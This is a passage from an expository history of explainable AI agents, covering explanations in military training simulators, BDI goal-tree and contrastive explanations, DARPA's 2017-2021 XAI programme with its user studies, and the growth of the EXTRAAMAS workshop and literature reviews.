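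Lane, Core and colleagues give a sample conversation in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*. The user questions Gligoric, an enemy soldier, who is unhurt at 2 minutes 26 seconds. At 4:16 Gligoric reports that he is withdrawing and, when the user asks about his health, that he is dead. The user then turns to Private Evans, whose team was clearing a room in the post office, goes back to 2:32 and asks what Evans was shooting at. The answer gives only a location, so the user has to work out whether Evans's team was involved in Gligoric's death.

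Gomboc and colleagues listed the questions the system could answer and noted a "total absence of why-style questions". Before a team enters a room, for example, one soldier throws in a grenade to suppress enemy fire. The simulation stored this as a step in a procedure, without its purpose, so the system could not explain why the soldier threw the grenade or suggest an alternative. Other behaviour, such as which soldiers entered first, was determined by program code that the explanation system could not interpret.

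The logs often lacked even simpler facts, so the researchers had to watch a run of the simulation and enter by hand each soldier's role and the start and end of each phase of the mission. Answers based on these times would be wrong if a unit abandoned the plan and withdrew. Full Spectrum Command's log, by contrast, had too much detail. In one extract, the program created a task and updated it four times within two thousandths of a second to fill in the details of a single order. A literal explanation of these entries would have described a soldier who kept changing his mind.

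Gomboc and colleagues concluded that developers must plan for explanation from the start, by storing each character's goals and the conditions and effects of each action in a form that other software can read. If a simulator doesn't store this information, someone can write a separate description of its behaviour by hand. But Core and colleagues warn that whoever changes the behaviour must remember to change the description too. If they forget, the explanations will no longer match what the simulator does.

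Core and colleagues made more progress on explaining why characters act as they do, in a simulation that taught negotiation. The trainee plays an Army captain who has to persuade a virtual doctor to move his clinic to a safer place. In the sample session, the captain admits that the Army is planning an attack, and the doctor ends the conversation. An automated tutor then tells the trainee to question the doctor, who explains that the negotiation failed because he no longer trusted the captain. The software calculated this trust as a value from the captain's familiarity, credibility and shared goals. The explanation was meant to teach the trainee how to earn the trust of a person like the doctor.

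Explanation also helped developers validate their characters. Suppose an observer is checking the trustworthiness of a simulated rifleman who never checks the rules of engagement. The observer might have to watch many runs before the rifleman fires when the rules forbid it. Core and colleagues point out that the observer could instead ask about a single shot and see whether the rules played any part in the decision.

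### Explanations from a goal tree

In the Netherlands, Maaike Harbers, Joost Broekens and their colleagues worked with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, whose software already stores their goals and beliefs. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2011) observe in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior* that it is useless to say that someone did something because she intended to do it. The beliefs and goals behind an agent's intention (the course of action it has settled on) are more informative than the intention itself.

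A programmer can draw such an agent's behaviour as a tree, with the main goal at the top, smaller goals branching off below it, and actions at the ends of the branches. The software can explain an action by citing the goal directly above it, known as the parent goal. It can also cite the belief that made the action possible or appropriate, or what the agent planned to do next.

Harbers, Broekens and colleagues argue in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* that trainees need to understand why the other players in a simulation behave as they do. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2009) mention firefighting in *A Study into Preferred Explanations of Virtual Agent Behavior* as one of the tasks people train for with virtual characters.

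Imagine that a trainee commander orders a virtual firefighter to search the ground floor of a burning house. In the replay, he climbs the stairs instead. He may have misheard her, or he may have heard a cry for help and disobeyed on purpose. If he misheard, she should practise giving clearer orders. If he disobeyed, she should have planned for a rescue. The three kinds of explanation would look something like this:

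| The explanation cites | If he misheard the order | If he heard a cry for help |
|---|---|---|
| The parent goal | "I wanted to search the upper floor." | "I wanted to rescue the person upstairs." |
| The enabling belief | "I believed that you had ordered me upstairs." | "I believed that someone was trapped upstairs." |
| The next action | "I wanted to open the bedroom door." | "I wanted to open the bedroom door." |

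Knowing the next action doesn't help the commander, because it is the same whether the character was attempting a rescue or misheard. The parent goal is enough to explain a rescue attempt, but only the character's belief reveals a misunderstanding.

In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues compared these three kinds of explanation in a simpler setting, an agent that cooks pancakes. They assigned 30 people evenly to the three kinds, and each person rated explanations of 11 actions for usefulness and naturalness. Explanations that gave the parent goal were rated slightly higher on average, but the best kind depended on the action, and for three of the 11 actions giving the next goal worked better.

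The participants also composed their own explanations from elements of the tree. Broekens and colleagues concluded from these that the explanation of every action seemed to need at least one element besides the parent goal. They suggested, for instance, that an explanation of a step in a sequence should include the belief that enabled it. They also advised designers to give each parent goal meaningful content, since a goal that only stands for "choose one of these" explains nothing.

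The small advantage of the parent goal is weak evidence because each group had only 10 people. The ratings also measured whether people liked the explanations. Testing whether explanations help trainees learn would require comparing what they learned with and without them.

### Contrastive explanations in 2026

The commander in the example really wants to know why the firefighter went upstairs instead of searching the ground floor. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends an earlier method for explaining BDI agents so that it can answer questions of this form, and also treats trust as an outcome to measure.

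The earlier method collects three kinds of reason from the goal tree:

- **Desires** are the goals above the action, leaving out those that only represent a choice between options.
- **Beliefs** include the conditions that made the action possible and the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
- **Valuings** are preferences, such as preferring free coffee to better coffee from a shop. If an option was available and the agent passed it over, the method infers that the agent preferred what it chose.

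For a contrastive question, Winikoff's algorithm finds where in the tree the path to the actual action separates from the path to the alternative, or foil. It drops the goals that both actions serve and any choices made higher up the tree. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the person would have asked about those if they had been surprising.

In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can use a staff card in the kitchen, visit a colleague called Ann who has a coffee machine, or pay at a shop. It begins by fetching its own staff card. The full explanation of this action has six parts, and only two remain if someone asks why it didn't borrow a colleague's card:

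| Part of the full explanation | In the contrastive answer |
|---|---|
| It wanted coffee from the kitchen. | Dropped, because either card serves this goal |
| A staff card was available. | Dropped, because this is a condition for kitchen coffee with either card |
| Ann was not in her office. | Dropped, because this concerns where to get coffee |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | Dropped, because this also concerns where to get coffee |
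| It had its own card. | Kept |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's. | Kept |

When people leave the foil unstated, as they often do, the algorithm tries as a foil every action that the agent could have started with at a choice in the tree, and keeps any reason that answers at least one of the resulting questions. If *E*(*X*/*f*) is the set of reasons for doing *X* instead of *f*, the answer is the union of *E*(*X*/*f*) over all valid foils *f*.

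Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees, each with at least 20 nodes, to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones. The difference grew with the length of the full explanation. Once full explanations had more than 10 parts, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant.

Winikoff then ran an online experiment. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each, and saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Of 161 responses, he excluded 30 for failing attention checks and 27 because their answers to short and long questions about trust disagreed. This left 104 people, or about 35 per group.

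The contrastive group trusted both machines more than the full-explanation group did. On a five-point scale, the contrastive group's median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. The full-explanation group's medians were 3.0 and 3.17, but Winikoff reverses which machine each belongs to between two passages. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone).

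People who saw no explanation had median trust of 3.33 in the robot and 3.5 in the drone, and neither full nor shorter explanations changed trust significantly from these levels. In two scenarios, people who saw no explanation were significantly more confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who saw a full one. The shorter explanations may therefore have avoided damage that the full ones caused, without producing more trust than no explanation. Winikoff suspects that explanations reduce trust and confidence when they are too long or complex.

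There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Winikoff used the trust answers that the study was comparing to exclude 27 responses as inconsistent, about a fifth of those that had passed the attention checks. In two scenarios, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but its full explanation cited a task to guide the first responder. This mismatch could have lowered trust regardless of the explanation's length. The machines also acted sensibly in every scenario, so the experiment could not test whether explanations lower people's trust in a machine that makes mistakes.

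When Winikoff showed participants both kinds of explanation, they preferred the shorter, contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where the contrastive explanation failed, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The explanation was that it had a spatula, which answers someone who expected it to toss the pancake in the air. Anyone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was ready, but the algorithm had filtered this out. Winikoff recommends making sure the foil matches what the user expected, for example by letting users name it themselves.

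## DARPA's explainable AI programme, 2015 to 2021

Characters in military training simulators mostly followed hand-coded procedures, but by 2015 the US Department of Defense wanted machines that could learn their own behaviour and work alongside soldiers as partners. That year its research agency, DARPA, began to plan a programme to make such machines explain themselves. The research ran from 2017 to 2021, and the programme became the best known in explainable AI.

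### The military reason

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's public description of the programme, predicts autonomous systems that will "perceive, learn, decide, and act on their own", but says they will be less effective if they can't explain their decisions and actions to the people who use them. Soldiers would need explanations to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their machine partners. In May 2022, a year after the programme ended, the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) published a notice, *XAI*, that gave the same reason for explainable AI and still described such systems as "on the horizon".

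The success of machine learning had made the problem urgent. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) is a retrospective by the programme's managers and its evaluator. They recall that early AI systems could print their chains of reasoning but were expensive to build and failed in messy real situations. The learned models that replaced them worked much better but were opaque.

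DARPA aimed for appropriate, or calibrated, trust. Gunning's (2016) slides for prospective applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions that a user should be able to answer about a system, including "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

David Gunning created the programme and managed it until 2019. He said in TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) that DARPA likes to work on technology that benefits everyone, but that there were "certainly significant defense needs for this".

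### Eleven developers, a psychology team and an evaluator

DARPA spent a year consulting researchers and called for proposals in August 2016. Gunning expected 8 to 12 developer teams, each costing roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA chose 11, and they started work in May 2017. At those rates, 11 teams would cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years.

The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analytics, a system searches large collections of video and other media and recommends items to an intelligence analyst, who decides which to pursue. In autonomy, a system learns a policy for carrying out missions, and a human operator has to decide how to use it. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, divided the teams like this:

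| Problem area | Lead organisations |
|---|---|
| Autonomy only | Oregon State University, PARC, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Data analytics only | SRI International, Raytheon BBN, University of Texas at Dallas, Texas A&M University, Rutgers University |
| Both | University of California, Berkeley; Charles River Analytics; University of California, Los Angeles |

The plans for autonomy varied. PARC, a research company in California, planned to explain the behaviour of a simulated drone, and Carnegie Mellon listed service robots and the electricity grid among its test problems. Oregon State and Charles River Analytics planned to use video games. Games and simulators let researchers repeat the same situation for every participant, but they are better suited to testing understanding than trust because nothing is at stake.

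Each developer team had to build an explainable model and an interface to present the explanations. DARPA grouped the possible models by strategy. A team could alter a neural network so that it learned features people could understand, use a different kind of model that was easier to follow, or treat a finished system as a black box and experiment on it to derive a simpler model of its behaviour. DARPA assumed that the most accurate methods were usually the hardest to explain, and wanted a range of techniques so that future engineers could choose how much accuracy to give up in exchange for explainability.

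A twelfth team, at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results.

### Testing whether an operator delegates well

In the autonomy problem, an operator directs autonomous systems through a series of missions. A system learns its policy in simulation, flies a mission and explains its behaviour in an after-action review. The operator then decides which future tasks to delegate to it. The review was meant to teach the operator about the machine's mistakes, as Army trainers had used such reviews to teach captains about their own. Gunning told the teams to explain high-level decisions that would mean something to the operator and to leave out low-level motor control.

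Suppose a drone is delivering medical supplies to three outposts and turns back after the second. The review might show that it predicted strong wind on the last leg and gave a high weight to returning undamaged. An operator who understands this will send a crewed helicopter on urgent deliveries in bad weather and keep the drone for calm days. Without the explanation, she might ground the drone altogether or send it out in a storm with blood for a transfusion.

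To measure the effect of explanations, Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, set out four experimental conditions:

1. **Control:** the user works with a standard system that cannot explain itself.
2. **Without explanation:** the user works with the team's new system, but sees no explanations.
3. **Partial explanation:** the user sees only some parts of the explanation.
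4. **With explanation:** the user sees all of it.

Comparing the second and fourth conditions gives the effect of the explanation, because the underlying system is the same in both. The third helps show which parts of the explanation matter. Comparing the first two shows whether making the system explainable made it better or worse at the task. An experiment with only the first and last conditions could not separate these effects. If operators did better with the new drone, it might be because of its explanations or because it flew better.

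DARPA planned five measures. Users would rate how clear and useful the explanations were. Researchers would test users' mental models, meaning their understanding of how the system works, partly by asking them to predict what it would do next. The third measure was how well users performed the task. The fourth, which Gunning marked as "extra credit", was whether users could find and correct the system's errors. The fifth, "appropriate future use and trust", combined reliance with trust.

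In the IHMC team's diagram of the process, an explanation changes the user's mental model, a better mental model leads to better performance, and appropriate trust gradually replaces the user's initial trust or mistrust.

### Reward decomposition

The Oregon State team, led by Alan Fern, developed a way to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning. Many such agents estimate a Q-value for each available action and pick the action with the highest value. The Q-value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s*, usually with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones.

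A Q-value is a poor explanation. If a drone gives one route a Q-value of 4 and another a 3, the operator can see which route scored higher and by how much, but not whether it is safer, faster or cheaper.

Reward decomposition keeps the different kinds of reward separate. Before training, the designer divides the reward into a set of types *C*, such as safety and fuel. The total reward at each step is still the sum over the types:

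*R*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *R*<sub>c</sub>(*s*, *a*), for all types *c* in *C*.

The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so the same holds for the Q-values:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*<sub>c</sub>(*s*, *a*).

The agent learns a separate estimate for each type, often with a separate neural network, and adds them up to choose an action. To explain why it chose *a* instead of *b*, the software subtracts one action's values from the other's, type by type:

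Δ<sub>c</sub> = *Q*<sub>c</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>c</sub>(*s*, *b*).

For a drone with two possible routes, the result might look like this:

| | Safety | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Route B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A minus B | +3 | −2 | +1 |

The drone takes route A rather than route B because an advantage of 3 in safety outweighs a disadvantage of 2 in fuel. This is a contrastive explanation, with route B as the foil. An operator who knows that fuel is scarce this week can see that the drone may be giving fuel too little weight.

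A system with many reward types would produce a long list of differences. The Oregon State team therefore proposed a shorter version with only the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If route A had advantages of 5, 2 and 1 and disadvantages adding up to 4, the advantage of 5 would be enough.

These explanations are faithful in one respect, since the agent does add up the numbers in the table and act on the total. But the total only makes sense if every network predicts what will happen under the drone's actual policy. Suppose the fuel network's estimates are based on the drone saving as much fuel as possible from now on, while the safety network's are based on it always taking the safest route. Both estimates will be too optimistic, because the drone can't do both, and the bars will describe journeys it will never make.

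The method also does not explain why the safety network gave route A a 6, and if a designer forgets to include noise as a reward type, noise will never appear in an explanation.

### What students understood about a game-playing agent

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested these explanations on 124 people at Oregon State University. They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Most participants (78%) had spent at least ten hours playing strategy games.

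The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack a target in one of four parts of a map. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost them for damage to itself or its allies. It had learned over 30,000 practice games from six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts.

Each participant followed 14 of the agent's decisions and at each one predicted what it would attack. Then the participant saw the agent's choice and, depending on the group, an explanation of it:

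- The control group saw only the action and its effect on the score.
- The saliency group also saw maps highlighting the objects that most influenced the agent's estimates.
- The rewards group saw bars for the six types of reward, for each possible action.
- The "everything" group saw both the maps and the bars.

At the end, participants wrote descriptions of how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored each description mainly on whether it included four basic ideas, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score.

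People who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (*p* = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, those who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (*p* = 0.012). The advantage of saliency maps was weaker and not significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.086). Both pooled comparisons included the people who had seen both kinds of explanation, so these results do not establish how well either kind works alone.

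The reward bars also revealed a flaw that the agent's behaviour did not show. The agent never seemed to attack a friend when it had another choice, yet its estimates included large penalties for attacking friends, even for actions aimed at enemies. This was because it had sometimes acted at random during training, and some of those actions had hurt its friends. It no longer acted randomly, but its estimates still included those expected penalties. Only eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all of them had seen the bars.

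The predictions were less encouraging, as no group improved over the 14 decisions. Participants made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that decision, so explanations could help only if people had learned something from earlier ones. On some counter-intuitive decisions, every group did worse than random guessing would have. At the tenth decision, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and everyone in the rewards group predicted this wrongly. The few people in the "everything" group who predicted it correctly seem to have combined the bars with the saliency maps, which showed how much the agent's own health mattered.

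More information could also make people worse at predicting. On three decisions, the "everything" group had the lowest accuracy and the control group the highest. In one of these, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while participants with more information tried to account for all of it. The "everything" group ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, even though participants had eight minutes for most decisions, far more than an operator would have with a drone in the air.

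For four other decisions, at least three-quarters of the control group predicted correctly without help. Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand, so that they don't slow down people who can already follow the agent. This would help with overload, but users who are confident but wrong may not request an explanation.

The experiment supports the first part of the IHMC team's chain, from explanation to mental model, but only when people are asked to describe the agent. An operator deciding what to delegate needs to predict what the agent will do. The researchers did not measure trust or ask anyone to delegate anything, so the study does not directly show whether the explanations would improve delegation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the result similarly, as a gain in understanding from reward decomposition that may have come with cognitive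 overload for some participants.

The Oregon State team later concluded that no combination of explanations had clearly outperformed the others. It suspected that the agent was part of the problem, because people can hardly form a coherent picture of an agent that has no coherent model of its world. The team then built an agent with an explicit model to see whether it would be easier to explain.

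### Probing an agent by changing its world

Charles River Analytics, a company in Massachusetts, led a team that experimented on trained agents to find out what caused their behaviour. Debrief, the earlier program that explained a simulated pilot's behaviour, had removed facts from the pilot's memory one at a time. A neural network has no list of facts to remove, so the team changed the game the agents were playing.

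Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player collects points by moving along lines on a board while avoiding enemies. The agent appeared to have clever tactics, such as hiding until an enemy had passed or dodging onto another line. But when the researchers removed one enemy, which should have made the game easier, the agent's average score fell sharply, and it fell further when they removed more. The agent seemed to be using the enemies' positions as signals for where to move, and not to have learned a robust strategy for avoiding them.

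Someone who only watched the agent play would probably have credited it with tactics it did not have. An intervention can correct this mistake because it tests a specific claim. For example, if the agent is hiding from enemies, it should not need to hide when they are gone.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), who were on the same team, applied the idea to saliency maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They reviewed how researchers had used these maps to explain game-playing agents and found that many of the resulting claims were subjective and impossible to refute. They then tested some of the claims by changing the games, and concluded that saliency maps are best used to form hypotheses about an agent, not to explain it.

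Druce and colleagues turned their interventions into an explanation for users. Their interface had three main parts:

- A graph plotted two warning signs as the game went on. One was the gap between the reward the agent expected and what it actually got. The other was how different the current situation was, in the network's own internal representation, from anything in its training.
- A short text interpreted the graph.
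- A set of "what if" panels showed altered versions of the current game, with an extra line on the board, for instance, or with the player in another place. A green border meant that the agent would still have earned more than 75% of its usual reward, and a red border that it would have earned less.

The graph could not have worked live. To calculate the gap in reward, the software had to play the game to the end first.

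The researchers tested the interface on 18 people, some of whom used a plain version without explanations. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.32 with explanations and 2.6 without. This difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.058), although the abstract describes it as significant. The reported *p*-value matches a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction, and the more usual two-sided test would give about 0.12. Acceptance of the system was significantly higher with explanations, at 4.02 compared with 2.67. However, the acceptance questions were about whether the interface helped people understand how the agent would perform in different conditions, and the plain version had no features for that.

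Since the agents were brittle, an accurate explanation should have lowered trust in them, at least in unfamiliar situations. The study also included a better test of calibrated trust, in which participants looked at 36 frozen moments from the game and predicted how well each of three agents would perform. Participants given explanations did only slightly better, and Druce and colleagues accept that these participants may not have understood the agents much better.

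Other researchers continue to explain agents through cause and effect. *CausalXRL* (2026) presents causal graphs of an agent's behaviour in a real-time strategy game. Participants with access to its local causal model answered multiple-choice questions more accurately and rated the model highly for trust. Some had trouble with the feedback loops in the graphs.

### What DARPA reported in 2021

By the end of the programme, about 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 presentation by the manager who succeeded Gunning, lists the main findings. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that only gave decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting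 an explanation could also make users perform worse.

It makes sense that explanations help most when the system is wrong. Suppose a drone proposes 20 actions, of which 18 are good. An operator who approves everything will be right 18 times. Explanations can improve on that only by helping her spot the bad proposals, and they can do harm by leading her to reject some of the good ones. Nobody knows in advance which two are bad, so the drone has to explain all 20, and the operator has to spend time on 18 explanations that can't improve her decision.

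Turek's summary gives no effect sizes for these findings. About 10,800 of the participants, or 85%, were unsupervised, which usually meant they completed the study online through a service such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Large online samples are good for detecting small differences in understanding, but they are less informative about trust because people answering questions at home have little at stake.

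Turek also reported that users trusted a system significantly more when they could give it advice than when it only explained itself. The finding came from Berkeley's research on self-driving cars, in which people could give the car written rules. Gunning and colleagues call the result intriguing, and expect people to prefer systems that they can quickly correct. The extra trust may be justified, because advice can supply knowledge the system missed in training, and Turek says that it made the cars safer. But people may also trust the system more simply because they enjoy having a say, which would be a bad reason. One way to test this would be to let some users give advice that the car ignores, and see whether their trust rises as much.

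The studies also cast doubt on DARPA's assumption that making a system explainable reduces its accuracy. Gunning and colleagues found evidence that training a system to explain itself can improve its performance, because the explanations give it more to learn from, though they caution that this may not happen in every case. Berkeley researchers used a method developed for explanation to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right evidence, and its accuracy in identifying birds rose from 82.3% to 85.0%.

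### Where the programme fell short

DARPA asked the IHMC team for a computational model of explanation, a program that could predict how well an explanation would work. This "proved to be a bridge too far", according to Gunning and colleagues. The team instead produced descriptive models, which helped researchers design experiments but could not predict the results, so developers still had to test each new explanation on people.

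The teams also found no single kind of explanation that suits everyone. Gunning and colleagues compare an AI system to a doctor, who explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They thought AI systems were still far from being able to adapt their explanations to such a wide range of people. The programme did leave a public collection of its software, papers and lessons, called XAITK.

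DARPA also changed its plan for a common test. It had intended each team to demonstrate its system on its own problem first and then on one of two shared problems, so that the evaluator could compare the teams. The programme's leaders soon decided they would learn more from a variety of problems. This gave the teams more freedom, but it meant that operators never reviewed the same drone missions with different teams' explanations and then chose what to delegate.

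In the final year, Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory and his colleagues instead scored the design of each team's user studies, including the choice of task, participants and analysis. A high score meant that a team had tested its explanations properly, but it did not measure how useful those explanations were to an operator.

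## How workshops, grants and laws built a research field

In May 2019, about halfway through DARPA's programme, four researchers from universities in Sweden and Switzerland started an annual workshop on explainable agents. They called it EXTRAAMAS, short for "EXplainable, TRansparent Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems", and held it at AAMAS, a large international conference for agent researchers. By then researchers had reasons besides trust to work on explanation, because European law had begun to mention it and research funders had begun to pay for it.

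### The EXTRAAMAS workshop

According to the 2019 call for papers from EXTRAAMAS, people were relying more on autonomous systems, and the reasoning of those systems was getting harder to understand. The public had noticed, and as a result "new legal constraints and grant solicitations have been defined to enforce transparency and explainability". Its legal example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had taken effect a year earlier. The call also cites studies in which explanations helped users overcome discomfort, confusion and self-deception.

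*Call for Papers* (Kampik, 2019), posted to a mailing list that January, listed four aims for a workshop. One was to discuss real cases where unexplained behaviour causes problems "that can be resolved by explainability", which assumes that explanation is the remedy. Another was to assess how explanations affect the behaviour of users and agents, which left open whether they help. The advisory board included Tim Miller, who had called the link between explanation and trust a "running hypothesis".

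The organisers thought agent research could contribute two things to explainable AI. One was personalised explanation. A health coach or recommendation program often already stores its user's age, expertise and situation to give good advice, and it could also use this information to decide how to explain that advice. For instance, a diabetes assistant might tell a ten-year-old that a snack will stop her feeling shaky, and tell her father what her glucose level was.

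The other contribution concerned teams of agents, or of agents and people, whose members need information about one another's status, abilities and limits. In these teams, an explanation can pass from one machine to another. If the drone in the earthquake example reports to the coordinating robot that it skipped the east stairwell because it believed the tracked robot had claimed that area, the coordinator can send one of them back. The explanation helps the robots coordinate, so it would be useful even if the fire officer already trusted all three completely.

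The workshop has stayed small. *Explainable, Transparent Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Calvaresi, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) contains 12 of the 23 papers submitted to the first meeting. A second volume with the same title (Calvaresi, Najjar and colleagues, 2020) contains eight of 20 submissions, plus a paper describing a demonstration. The workshop was busiest in 2021, when it met online and accepted 20 of 32 submissions for *Explainable and Transparent Artificial Intelligence and Multi-Agent Systems* (Calvaresi, Najjar and colleagues, 2021).

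| Year | Submissions | Papers published | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| 2020 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 2021 | 32 | 20 | 63% |
| 2022 | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| 2023 | 26 | 16 | 62% |
| 2024 | 25 | 13 | 52% |
| 2025 | 23 or 24 | 13 | 54% or 57% |

The two figures for 2025 come from conflicting descriptions of the same book, *Explainable, Trustworthy, and Responsible AI and Multi-Agent Systems* (Calvaresi, Najaar and colleagues, 2025). The University of Bologna's catalogue entry gives 24 submissions, but it lists exactly the same topics as the 2024 volume, so someone may have copied the text from the year before. A bookseller's description gives 23, with a new list of topics, and is probably right.

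Meanwhile, AAMAS received 1,455 full papers for its main track in 2026, around 50% more than its previous record, according to Papadopoulos (2026), in *The 25th International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS 2026)*. Interest in explanation hasn't necessarily stalled, because researchers can send papers on it to the main track or to another workshop. NEXUS, one of the 17 events in AAMAS's *Workshops* for 2026, is also about explainable and trustworthy systems, and its organisers describe the opacity of deep learning as a major barrier to adoption.

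In 2025 the organisers changed the workshop's name, replacing "Transparent" with "Trustworthy, and Responsible". Calvaresi, Najaar and colleagues (2024) edited the last volume under the old name. The acronym stayed the same because the new words also supply a T and an R. The new name is more ambitious, because showing that a system is trustworthy takes evidence about performance as well as explanations. It is also closer to the proposal by Kästner and colleagues that engineers should aim at trustworthiness instead of trust.

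The change shows in the 2026 call for EXTRAAMAS, the *8th International Workshop on EXplainable, Trustworthy, and Responsible AI and Multi-Agent Systems*. One of its four tracks covers law and ethics, including compliance with the EU's AI Act, liability and deception. Another covers agents built on language models, including whether their explanations are faithful. The organisers want systems that "explain-to-decide rather than merely explain-after", which would give the fire officer her explanation before she sends in the crew. The older argument remains in the track on negotiation and group decisions, where the call describes transparent and trustworthy interaction as essential for "understanding, trust, and effective collaboration".

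### What the 2019 review found

Anjomshoae and colleagues presented their literature review at AAMAS in the same week as the first workshop. Three of the four authors were also among the workshop's four organisers. They had an interest in the field's success, but their findings are quite critical of it.

The review covered 62 of the 303 papers found by searching four databases for work published since 2008. To qualify, a paper had to propose or build something, and its agent had to explain itself through a deliberate act of communication, such as a sentence, a picture, a coloured light or a movement. The review therefore excluded robots that avoid the need for explanation by behaving as people expect, and it also excluded data-driven XAI.

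The number of papers rose from two in 2009 to 18 in 2018, though not steadily. Only one appeared in 2014, and 30, almost half the total, appeared in the last two years. Anjomshoae and colleagues suggest that the GDPR and general enthusiasm for explainable AI might be responsible. Their figures by country are evidence against the GDPR as the main cause, because researchers in the United States contributed to 33 papers, more than those in all European countries combined. The Netherlands (11) and the UK (9) came next. DARPA funding is at least as plausible a cause for that period, although yearly paper counts can't separate its effect from the GDPR's.

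The review also lists the reasons that each paper gave for providing explanations. Many gave more than one. After removing two duplicate entries, the list comes to this:

| Reason | Papers, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Transparency (showing how the system works inside) | 28 |
| Trust | 22 |
| Collaboration | 16 |
| Communicating the agent's intentions | 12 |
| Control | 8 |
| Education | 4 |
| Debugging | 3 |

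Trust was the second most common reason, but only 22 of the 62 papers gave it. Half of those 22 also listed transparency, and Anjomshoae and colleagues describe the two as going "hand in hand". Some of the other reasons closely resemble the argument from delegation. "Control", for example, includes using explanations to decide how much autonomy to grant an agent, which is roughly the fire officer's problem.

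Most of the researchers had no theory of what an explanation is. Anjomshoae and colleagues found no basis in social science or psychology in 39 of the papers they reviewed. The rest drew mainly on folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, or on theory of mind, the study of how people attribute mental states to others. In 22 papers the researchers did not say what kind of agent design produced the explanations, and in another 18 they devised a method for their own problem. The most common established design was the belief-desire-intention agent, used in nine papers.

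Personalised explanation, the first of the workshop's proposed contributions, was rare. In 10% of the papers the agent adapted its explanation to the user, for example to a child's age, and in another 6% it adapted to both the user and the situation. In 43% it adapted to the situation alone, and in the remaining 41% to neither. Explanation to other agents, the second contribution, was even rarer, as almost all the agents explained themselves to people.

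About a third of the papers (32%) contained no evaluation at all. Another 59% reported a study with users, often in a fairly simple scenario, and 9% used a computational measure. Anjomshoae and colleagues then had at least two reviewers grade each paper on four points, and averaged the grades:

| | Good | Arguable | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Description of the context and study design | 17 | 24 | 21 |
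| Results | 12 | 23 | 27 |
| Discussion of limitations | 9 | 30 | 23 |

Researchers learned to argue for explanation well before they learned how to test it. The grades are judgements by people who worked in the same field, but their involvement in the field probably makes the low marks for results more credible.

Anjomshoae and colleagues recommended connecting the explanation software to the agent's reasoning, which most agent designs did not support. They also wanted agents to keep a record of what each user already knows and update it after every exchange. Because one message is often not enough, they added a feedback step in which the user's response to one explanation informs the next. For example, an officer who hears "I turned back because of the water" may need to ask how deep it was.

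### Later reviews and a nurse's rota

Two years later, Sado and colleagues began their review with the "trust-related challenges" of neural networks. They found that work on explainable agents had spread from a few areas in 2016, such as navigation and healthcare, to many others by 2020, and attributed the growth to pressure from governments. The EU, the United States and China had all made AI and robotics economic priorities.

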